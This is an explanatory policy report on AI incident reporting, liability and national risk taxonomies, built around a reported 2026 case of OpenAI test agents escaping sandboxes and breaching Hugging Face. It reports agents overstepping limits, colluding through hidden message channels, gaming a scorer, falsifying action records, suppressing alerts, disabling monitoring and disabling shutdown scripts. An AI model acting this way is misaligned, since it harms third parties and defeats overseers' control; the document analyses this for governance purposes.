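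The critics' best reply is that technical expertise doesn't entitle a company to decide how much risk other people should bear. A developer may know better than any official how to measure a model's hacking ability, but it has no special knowledge of how many disabled hospitals would be acceptable, and it earns money by releasing the model. This argument is convincing for setting the acceptable level of risk, but much less so for designing tests, because fixed rules would probably become outdated. Governments could reasonably set the limits on harm while experts inside and outside the companies develop and revise the tests.

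Someone also has to check whether companies keep their commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, match each company's role and include evidence that the public can verify, such as a report six months after signing. If the White House had required such reports, it could have asked by spring 2024 why so many companies had nothing to report on the security of their model weights.

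## What happens when an AI agent causes a security breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. For Hugging Face, this was a fairly ordinary breach involving stolen credentials and copied files, and older reporting laws cover it well enough. OpenAI's role is harder to classify, because computer-crime law applies to a person who meant to break in, and California's AI law mainly covers deaths and injuries.

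### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The agents worked in isolated environments called sandboxes and were not supposed to reach the internet or each other. OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products so that the results would show the models' full abilities.

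Many of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among these. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left each other messages in a shared service that supplied software packages, used flaws in that service to reach the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold something useful.

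METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, though OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. Either way, the attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scoring program didn't include the check they were trying to defeat.

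The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's technical report states that the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no sign of tampering with the company's public models and said the company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data.

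OpenAI had several earlier warnings:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet during training, and around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the package service, and takes it offline |
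| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it contacts Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

This timeline comes from OpenAI, since the earlier events and the company's response were outside METR's scope. METR's own findings are also limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and let OpenAI remove non-public information, though they report that they noted any important removals.

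Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. According to California's later lawsuit, OpenAI claims it learned only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report instead describes an internal alert on 19 July that led staff to the link to the attack, which they confirmed by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. The order matters because most reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident.

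### How regulators responded

Attorneys general from 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls the event a "massive" data breach, although nobody has published evidence of a large leak of personal data. OpenAI had already promised to slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

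California chose a different label when it sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats OpenAI's testing as a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something the whole community relies on, such as safe roads or clean water. In this case, the community relies on the security of internet-connected computers. The state also claims that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive.

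The nuisance claim does not require deciding what the agents wanted, or whether they can want anything. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and that its agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases with health information. The court has yet to test any of these allegations.

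In its complaint, California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state received mostly public material, blog posts and redacted messages in response to its subpoenas. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general, published detailed technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards.

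European Commission officials told Foo (2026) on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before making them public. Anthropic's models had hacked three companies during tests. The officials left open whether they would follow up formally. By October, the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Who must report, and how fast

Several reporting rules could apply to an attack like this, depending on where the companies operate and what the agents reach.

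| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | The state's new AI oversight office | 72 hours |
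| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Model developer | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | System provider | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
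| NIS 2 | Significant incident | Affected organisation | National cybersecurity authority or response team | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report within a month of the second |
| GDPR | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Controller | Data-protection regulator; also the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours for the regulator; without undue delay for the people |
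| Cyber Resilience Act (from 11 September 2026) | Exploited vulnerability or severe incident | Manufacturer | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report |
| China's incident-reporting measures | Incident graded "relatively major" or above | Network operator | Provincial internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, the sector's authority and the police | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

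The cybersecurity and data laws require a report from the organisation that was attacked or whose product was faulty. Only the AI laws require one from the agent's developer. This difference matters because for a week Hugging Face knew about the intrusion but not its source, while the evidence of the source was in OpenAI's systems.

**California.** SB 53 applied to OpenAI in July, but the incident probably didn't meet its definition. A critical safety incident under SB 53 is one of four things:

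- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

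Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining criterion is deception, which doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets this exception as excluding the attack.

The exclusion is less clear than that, because ExploitGym was designed to make models hack, not to make them deceive OpenAI. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify records of their actions, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified parts. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, and that small falsifications don't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A later case looks closer to the definition. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents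 it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, apparently outside any such test.

**The EU AI Act.** Article 55 probably did apply, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, took part in the attack. The model's agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data into a public dataset. Article 55's duties start once a model is on the market, and OpenAI says that an internal research model, never meant for release, drove most of the attack. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies this as a gap. If only the internal model had been involved, those duties would have been much easier to dispute.

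The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Damage to a company's servers might count as serious harm to property. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it gives serious cybersecurity breaches their own reporting deadline.

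If OpenAI became aware of its models' role on 20 July, as it says, its first report was due on 25 July. It had briefed the Commission by then, but neither side has published a formal report on this attack. The report the Commission has confirmed is about a separate case, in which OpenAI's agents passed messages through a dormant German wiki for two months. TNW points out that it is unclear which deadline applies, if any, when agents misbehave without measurable harm, as they did there. The Commission doesn't regard reporting as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, though that doesn't stop a claimant from using the facts in a report.

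Article 73 does not apply here because a hacking test is not a high-risk system. It would apply if, for example, an attacker hijacked a tool that ranks job applicants and made it reject everyone over 50.

The NIS 2 directive could apply to Hugging Face if the company counts as a cloud provider of at least medium size that serves EU customers. In its notice, the company mentions reporting to law enforcement but not to a cybersecurity authority, so it is unclear whether it made a NIS 2 report. The attacker's autonomy poses little difficulty for the early warning under NIS 2, because a victim that saw its credentials had been stolen would reasonably report a suspected malicious act, even if it later turned out that no person had attacked it.

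The GDPR applies if the agents reached personal data about people in Europe. Unauthorised access to that data counts as a personal data breach even if the agents copied nothing. Whether Hugging Face had to notify a regulator depends on what the "limited internal data" contained and how likely the access was to put anyone at risk.

**The Cyber Resilience Act.** The attack happened two months before the Act's reporting duty took effect. The agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a commercial product from JFrog. If that happened now, JFrog would have to report any flaw it knew to be "actively exploited". But the Act's definition requires evidence that a "malicious actor" used the flaw, and an agent trying to pass a test does not fit that term well. Regulators would presumably read it broadly, since customers face the same danger whatever the agent's intent.

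**China.** The Chinese rules are hypothetical because they cover networks operated in China. They took effect on 1 November 2025 and define an incident broadly enough to include human error, attacks and software faults, so nobody would need to find a human attacker. They have four grades, and crossing either threshold in a row of this table is enough for that grade:

| Grade | People whose data leaks | Direct economic loss |
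| --- | --- | --- |
| Particularly major | More than 100 million | More than 100 million yuan |
| Major | More than 10 million | More than 20 million yuan |
| Relatively major | More than 1 million | More than 5 million yuan (about $715,000) |
| General | Fewer | Less |

Other criteria include outages of critical infrastructure. Based on the published facts, the same breach at a Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face might have counted only as a "general" incident, with no four-hour reporting deadline, unless the cost of rebuilding its systems exceeded 5 million yuan. TC260's framework lists attacks that agents start themselves, but the reporting rules classify incidents by the damage, regardless of who or what caused it.

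### The single entry point

A European company that suffers one breach may have to report it several times, in different formats and to different authorities. The Commission has proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, through which companies could file reports under NIS 2, the GDPR and three other laws. It also wants to extend the GDPR's reporting deadline to 96 hours and limit the GDPR reporting requirement to high-risk breaches.

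The EU had not adopted any of this by early December 2026, because it is part of the same package as the other pending GDPR changes. As proposed, the entry point wouldn't cover reports under the AI Act. OpenAI would still have reported to the AI Office separately, and nothing would have alerted officials that its report and Hugging Face's described the same event. Putting the same case number on both reports might help officials connect them more than a shared form would.

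### Can there be a break-in without a burglar?

Computer-crime laws usually require a guilty state of mind. The Budapest Convention covers access that is intentional and "without right". The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. To commit the offence of unauthorised access under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, a person must intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised.

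One of the agents, while considering whether to attack Hugging Face with a leaked credential, wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and then carried on. In an employee's messages, that sentence would be strong evidence that the employee knew the access was unauthorized. But an agent can't be a defendant, and the law has no established way to attribute its apparent knowledge to the company that ran it.

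So a prosecutor would have to look for a person at OpenAI who committed the offence. The staff who launched the test intended the agents to hack, but only inside the sandbox. According to OpenAI, nobody there linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended. The Budapest Convention's rule on poor supervision wouldn't help the prosecutor either, because it applies only if a person under the company's authority commits the offence.

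Recklessness is a more promising argument, since OpenAI restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its own services. But it doesn't work well under the American statute, which requires the access to be intentional even where recklessness is enough for the resulting damage.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, people would call it cyber-espionage and expect an indictment or sanctions. Hugging Face would have had to rebuild the same servers in either case, so the difference in response depends largely on intent.

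Legislators could close the gap by making it an offence to recklessly run an agent that breaks into other people's systems. But security researchers run automated attack tools every day, with permission and against agreed targets, and some of those tools will occasionally attack the wrong machine. An offence that covered every such mistake would discourage the people who find flaws before criminals do. It would be safer to limit the offence to people who ignored clear warnings that their agents had already escaped, and the events of May to July suggest that such cases occur.

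### Developer, operator and user

Intent matters less in civil law. In negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and caused damage as a result. Lawfare explains that people and companies owe this duty by default to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, so frontier developers are already exposed to claims for physical harm and property damage.

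In this case OpenAI developed the models, operated the agents and set their task. Usually different parties hold these roles. In the earlier example of a hospital's agent that breaks into a neighbouring clinic's systems to clear a backlog of appointments, an AI company built the model, the hospital ran the agent and a receptionist typed the instruction.

| Party | Possible theory | Main difficulty |
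| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Negligent training or testing, or a defective product | The hospital may have changed the agent or given it unsafe tools |
| Operator (the hospital) | Negligent supervision, or permissions that were too broad | It can't inspect the model and may not have been able to foresee the break-in |
| User (the receptionist) | Negligent or deliberate instructions | "Clear the backlog" is a normal thing to ask |

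The user should rarely be liable unless they asked for the break-in or saw it happening and let it continue. Whether the developer or the operator is liable depends on facts the clinic would struggle to get, such as what the model did in earlier tests and what the hospital's logs recorded. The developer's terms of service may also shift the cost to the hospital, but that contract can't take away the clinic's right to sue either of them.

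A negligence claim by Hugging Face against OpenAI would start with the warnings. OpenAI could reply that the agents used previously unknown flaws, and that other laboratories had similar problems. The first reply is weaker because agents had already escaped through the same service. The second isn't a complete defence, because American courts ask what precautions were reasonable, which may be more than an industry usually takes. In a well-known 1932 case, a court held a tugboat owner responsible for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although few tugs carried them. A court could similarly treat NIST's voluntary framework as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

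The type of loss may be a harder problem, because negligence law often doesn't compensate for purely financial losses. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that businesses near a huge gas leak couldn't recover income they lost because customers stayed away. Hugging Face would probably argue that its compromised servers were damaged property, so the cost of rebuilding them wasn't a purely financial loss. OpenAI could also try to reduce any award by pointing to the flaws in Hugging Face's software that let the agents in.

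Product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness, but it fits this case badly because OpenAI never sold the internal model. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill that would treat frontier models as products under state law and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. Courts could hold several companies in the supply chain each responsible for the whole loss, so the clinic could sue the developer or the hospital without first working out each one's share. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under them, so neither Hugging Face nor the clinic could.

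### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI

Existing criminal law applies more easily to a criminal's use of AI than to an attack on an AI system. If someone had ordered the same 700 agents to steal from Hugging Face, that person would have committed the same offence as someone who typed every command by hand, so no new legal concept is needed. The police may still find it hard to identify the culprit.

The law covers attacks on AI systems well when the attacker breaks in. A thief who enters OpenAI's network and copies a model's weights commits unauthorised access, and the company's security duties cover the same event. The law fits less well when the attacker doesn't need to break in. Someone who types crafted instructions into a public chatbot until it reveals private data had permission to use the chatbot. Someone who publishes false medical pages in the hope that a developer will train on them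 may never access the developer's computers. In such cases, prosecutors would probably need to use a fraud or data-damage offence, and the developer's duty to protect its own system becomes more important than the crime.

In the Hugging Face attack, AI agents planted a malicious dataset in an AI platform. This was an attack on AI infrastructure carried out by AI tools, but no criminal was involved.

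Safeguards against criminal use can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. A law that required stricter filters for everyone could make this problem worse unless it also provided access for verified defenders.

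### Is ordinary security law enough?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argues that ordinary security practice would probably have prevented such breaches. According to *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), large companies tested frontier models on internet-connected systems without basic precautions, then failed to notice most of the resulting breaches until long afterwards.

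Much of the evidence supports them. OpenAI let many tests share one set of credentials. It tested hacking ability in an environment with an indirect route to the internet, and continued after an alert had exposed the agents' message board. Its repairs were also conventional: stronger isolation, less network access and better alerts. California's complaint similarly dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. If autonomy became a separate legal category, a developer might blame its agents for a preventable failure.

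The strongest evidence for a separate category comes from the three days after 5 July. OpenAI's responders did roughly what a security team should do after an intrusion. They took the damaged service offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and told the vendor. On 8 July the agents found another way out. The responders had repaired the software, but the models that had attacked it were still running, with the same tendency to break rules when a task was impossible.

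A conventional incident report covers what the intruder reached and how the organisation closed the gap, but it might not reveal why an AI agent acted as it did. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, whether training had rewarded the behaviour, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the planned fixes address the cause. OpenAI found in its own analysis that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it.

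EFF's supporters could reply, probably correctly, that a good security team would have kept the tests offline until it understood why the agents had escaped. Complete isolation would have stopped this attack whatever the models' tendencies. Isolation is practical in a laboratory, but the hospital's booking agent needs access to outside systems to do its job, and the hospital can't disconnect it from everything it might misuse. To secure the agent, the hospital needs to know how the model behaves under pressure, which the developer knows and the hospital has no way to discover.

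Ordinary security practice therefore seems enough to prevent most accidents like this one, and negligence law can deal with much of the damage. But neither ensures that anyone outside the company hears about an escape that injures nobody. KQED notes that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures by July, though other developers may have had undisclosed ones.

A narrow reporting duty would fill that gap without creating a new kind of legal actor. The law could require a developer to report, within days, whenever one of its agents enters a system outside its test environment without permission, even if the model is not on sale and nobody is hurt. Limiting the duty to successful access would keep the number of reports manageable, because agents constantly try small forbidden things and a regulator with a few dozen staff can't read thousands of reports about blocked attempts. OpenAI's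 first report might then have been due in May, when agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a page on Hugging Face, about six weeks before they broke into its servers.

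## How far do national classifications agree?

Governments largely agree on the technical failures and attacks that AI could bring, but much less on harmful content, trade, and how serious a risk must be before a company has duties. Researchers have measured the overlap by sorting the contents of official documents into small categories and comparing them, but two documents can share a category even when only one requires anything.

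### What AIR 2024 compared

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, an early comparison by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024), coded eight government policies and 16 policies from nine AI companies. Two of the government policies were from the EU: the GDPR and the AI Act. One was American, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The other five were Chinese and covered recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and ethics reviews; they included TC260's 2024 requirements for chatbots.

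The researchers read every line themselves instead of using language models, which might have invented categories. They merged passages that described the same risk in different words. For example, OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without a professional's review, and Google prohibited the unlicensed practice of similar professions, so the researchers put both rules into shared categories. Only Google mentioned accounting, which became a category of its own. They ended up with 314 narrow categories, which they grouped into 45 broader ones, then 16, then four.

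Of the 45 categories, the EU's texts covered 23, the American order 20 and China's rules 23. Zeng and colleagues count seven that all three shared, but their text names ten:

- automated decision-making
- unsafe autonomous operation
- advice in heavily regulated industries
- unfair market practices
- misrepresentation
- violations of specific rights
- privacy violations
- types of sensitive data
- discrimination
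- other crimes

Some of these are hard to separate (sensitive data is presumably part of privacy), which may explain the lower count.

"Disrupting social order" appeared only in the Chinese policies. Among the nine companies, only DeepSeek and Baidu, both Chinese, had rules against it, so companies' rules seem to follow local law. Only the American order covered harm to workers' rights and job quality, and only the EU covered systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty.

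Agreement also depends on how finely the researchers divide a risk. Harassment, for instance, has 11 narrower categories, such as threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), and no company's policy covered more than six. Two companies could both prohibit harassment and still disagree about most of what it includes. The three governments agreed in more detail on automated decisions, because they all mentioned bias, missing human oversight and mistaken decisions.

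A government may also name a risk without regulating it. The EU's count falls from 23 risk categories to seven if only the AI Act's mandatory requirements are included, because many of the others come from explanatory passages that are not legally binding.

AIR 2024 is now mainly of historical interest because President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, a national standard has replaced TC260's chatbot requirements, and the EU has amended the AI Act. The ten shared categories don't include weapons or cyber-attacks, although TC260's framework and the EU's code of practice have since listed both.

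### Newer comparisons

Later studies cover far more documents but classify them with language models. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 950 laws, standards and other documents by the 24 risks in a taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to CSET, which took part in the project, they chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. An update in April 2026 covered more than 1,000 documents.

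The documents most often covered security weaknesses in AI systems, unreliable performance, privacy and transparency. They rarely covered environmental harm, concentration of power or risks from groups of interacting agents. But most of the documents are American, and many are only proposals. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that they don't represent the world, and that the model tends to overstate coverage when a text discusses governance. The map therefore provides good evidence of what American officials write about, but little evidence of whether China and the EU agree.

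*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents from the same collection, dated January 2020 to January 2026. It reports how many mentioned each risk, and how many of those described detailed measures against it.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | With detailed measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems, and attacks on them | 332 | 73 |
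| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyber-attacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 25 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 38 | 10 |
| Risks from several agents interacting | 9 | 1 |

Almost half of the documents mention attacks on AI systems, but only 22 percent of the documents that do so describe detailed measures. Among documents that mention weapons and AI-enabled attacks, the share is 43 percent. Only one of the 684 documents deals in detail with interactions between AI agents, and six months after the collection ended, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

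The study also compares this coverage with a survey of 272 experts, who rated how vulnerable each sector is to each risk from 1 to 5. It rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1 and subtracts the sector's share of the documents on that risk:

divergence = (rating − 1) / 4 − share of documents

Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud and scams (a rating of 5), and 20 percent of the federal documents on that risk mention finance, so the divergence is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Hung and colleagues use the scores only to rank sectors, because most are positive however well a sector is governed. The collection also leaves out general laws, so a bank could look neglected even though existing fraud and banking rules apply to its AI. The same problem affects any comparison of AI documents that ignores cybersecurity and data-protection law.

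*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post from April 2026, tries to distinguish between imposing duties to address a risk and only mentioning it. It scores 21 laws, frameworks and company policies on 29 risks, from 0 for no coverage to 3 for measures with enforcement. The average was 0.64, below the score for a bare mention. One person chose and scored the documents. Averaging also favours texts that try to cover everything, so a law written only to stop weapons misuse would score badly even if it worked.

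*Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by American state AI committees with the research literature. It counts a risk only if a report presents it as one, so it includes a warning that personal data might leak but not the statement that "data privacy is important." The same reports would show more agreement under a looser rule.

### Five risks, country by country

None of these studies covers the lists that governments use now. The table compares those lists on five risks. Its last column includes only duties in laws or rules that deal with AI, so it leaves out general laws such as those against hacking, which is a crime in all of these places.

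| Risk | Who lists it | Where a binding AI duty follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber-attack | China, the EU, the US standards agency NIST, California, New York, the UK, India | EU, for models with systemic risk; California, for large developers, mainly where a model attacks without human oversight |
| Weapons of mass destruction | China (in its 2024 and 2025 frameworks), the EU, NIST, California, New York, the UK (chemical and biological) | EU and California, for the same developers |
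| Loss of control | China, the EU, California, New York, the UK, India | EU and California, for the same developers |
| Harmful content and social stability | All eight jurisdictions in some form, but social stability mainly in China | China, for a wide range of content, including political; the EU, for sexual images and labelling; South Korea, for labelling; India, for labelling and removal |
| Loss of access to chips, software or AI services | China, India | None |

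New York's duties on the first three risks begin in January 2027. South Korea is missing from those rows because its law requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks but does not specify which risks.

The lists are closest on weapons. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This warning would fit in an American or European list with little change. But the framework is voluntary, while the EU and California can penalise a large developer that neglects its duties on this risk.

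In 2024, TC260 listed loss of control last among the ethical risks, as something that might happen "in the future" if AI copied itself, became self-aware and tried to seize control. By 2026, TC260 was citing reported cases of models that disabled shutdown scripts. NIST's list of generative AI risks still leaves out loss of control.

Governments agree about some of the worst content, such as sexual images of children, but not about political content. In 2024, China's TC260 listed threats to "ideological security" and the use of AI for "cognitive warfare" as risks. The EU's code of practice also covers large-scale manipulation, but it addresses how a model changes people's minds, for instance by deceiving them, rather than which political opinions they end up holding.

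NIST, the EU, China and India all treat supply chains as a source of AI risk. NIST and the EU focus mainly on flawed or insecure products from suppliers, while China and India also include the risk that a supplier stops delivering. The US is unlikely to accept a taxonomy that, like China's, lists export controls as an AI safety risk.

### One model under three thresholds

Thresholds based on training compute are easier to compare because they all count the same thing. Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The usual estimate gives:

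6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 2.4 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about a quarter of the 10^26 that California and South Korea use. The same model would reach the EU's threshold after about 8.3 trillion training tokens and the other two after about 83 trillion. The last column of the table is for the same model trained on 100 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

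| Law | Threshold | 20 trillion tokens | 100 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities | The same |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26, counting fine-tuning | Not covered | A frontier model, but the main duties apply only if the developer's revenue is above $500 million |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26, with further conditions | Not covered | Covered only if it also uses the most advanced technology and poses a broad and serious risk |

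The estimate itself needs care. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only the active ones count.

Biden's 2023 order also used 10^26, and the figure remains in use although the order is no longer in force. China has no equivalent number. In 2024, TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning abilities "have reached a certain threshold", but didn't specify the threshold. Its later grading method is based on what an application does, so it could put a small model in a high class.

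### Attempts at a common vocabulary

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into three groups. Malicious use includes cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, crime and manipulation. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks are effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. The report informs governments but doesn't recommend policies or impose duties on companies.

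Its third group gives "systemic risk" another meaning, and the EU and India already use the term differently. EU and Indian officials could sign a statement on reducing systemic risk and mean almost entirely different things by it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead classifies events. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or damaged property. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as an incident because it damaged the company's servers. The OpenAI agents' use of the German wiki was at most a hazard. The distinction could help the EU set a reporting deadline for such cases.

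In 2025, the OECD also proposed a common format for incident reports, with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. Countries could pool reports in this format even if their laws classified the same event differently. They would still have to agree on which harms to count, since an AI system's answer that China treats as a threat to national unity might not count as an incident anywhere else.

Standards from ISO, the international standards body, define terms and methods more than they list harms. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) points out that the standard requires impact assessments without listing the risks to assess, so an auditor needs another document for that. ISO's general definition of risk is broader than the one in the EU's AI Act, which covers only harm. ISO defines risk as any "effect of uncertainty on objectives",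 which includes a maker's risk that its chatbot will fail to attract customers.

Some researchers are trying to connect the existing lists instead of replacing them. MIT's repository has grown from about 700 risks to 1,725, drawn from 74 taxonomies and frameworks. It classifies each risk by cause and by area of harm, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). That paper expresses risks in a format that software can read, so that a company could search the records it keeps for one law when complying with another. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) extracts the sources of risk implied by the AI Act's high-risk requirements and checks whether existing taxonomies cover them.

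### Should governments share one taxonomy?

A shared taxonomy would save companies from classifying the same product again in every country. The EU, South Korea and China would each classify the hospital assistant by a different test, so its maker would have to explain the risk of a fatal delay in three different ways. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* records a discussion in which participants broadly agreed that having many frameworks is not a problem in itself, but that requirements diverge if nobody coordinates them.

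Common categories would also make it easier to find remedies. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) reviewed 13 documents that list ways to reduce AI risks. Some link each measure to a particular risk. Others don't link measures to risks at all, so a hospital worried about leaked records would have to work out for itself which of their measures help.

The main objection is that many of the differences are deliberate. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, cites AIR 2024 as evidence that national priorities shape how governments see AI risk. Zeng and colleagues wanted their taxonomy to give safety testing a common language, but they also write that forcing companies to avoid some of its categories, such as "subverting state power", amounts to censorship. A chatbot tested against all 314 categories could lose marks for criticising a government,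 but without the Chinese categories the list would no longer describe what Chinese law requires.

This objection is convincing for political content and trade but weak for technical failures. A poisoned dataset or an agent with too many permissions is the same problem in China and the EU, and sharing a name for it wouldn't oblige them to choose the same penalty. Agreement may also be possible on catastrophic risks, since TC260's 2026 framework calls for research into common norms for dealing with them.

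Governments could also keep their own lists and publish tables showing which categories match. This is more realistic than a single taxonomy, though still difficult. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* compares its ten main categories with TC260's and finds clear equivalents for only four.
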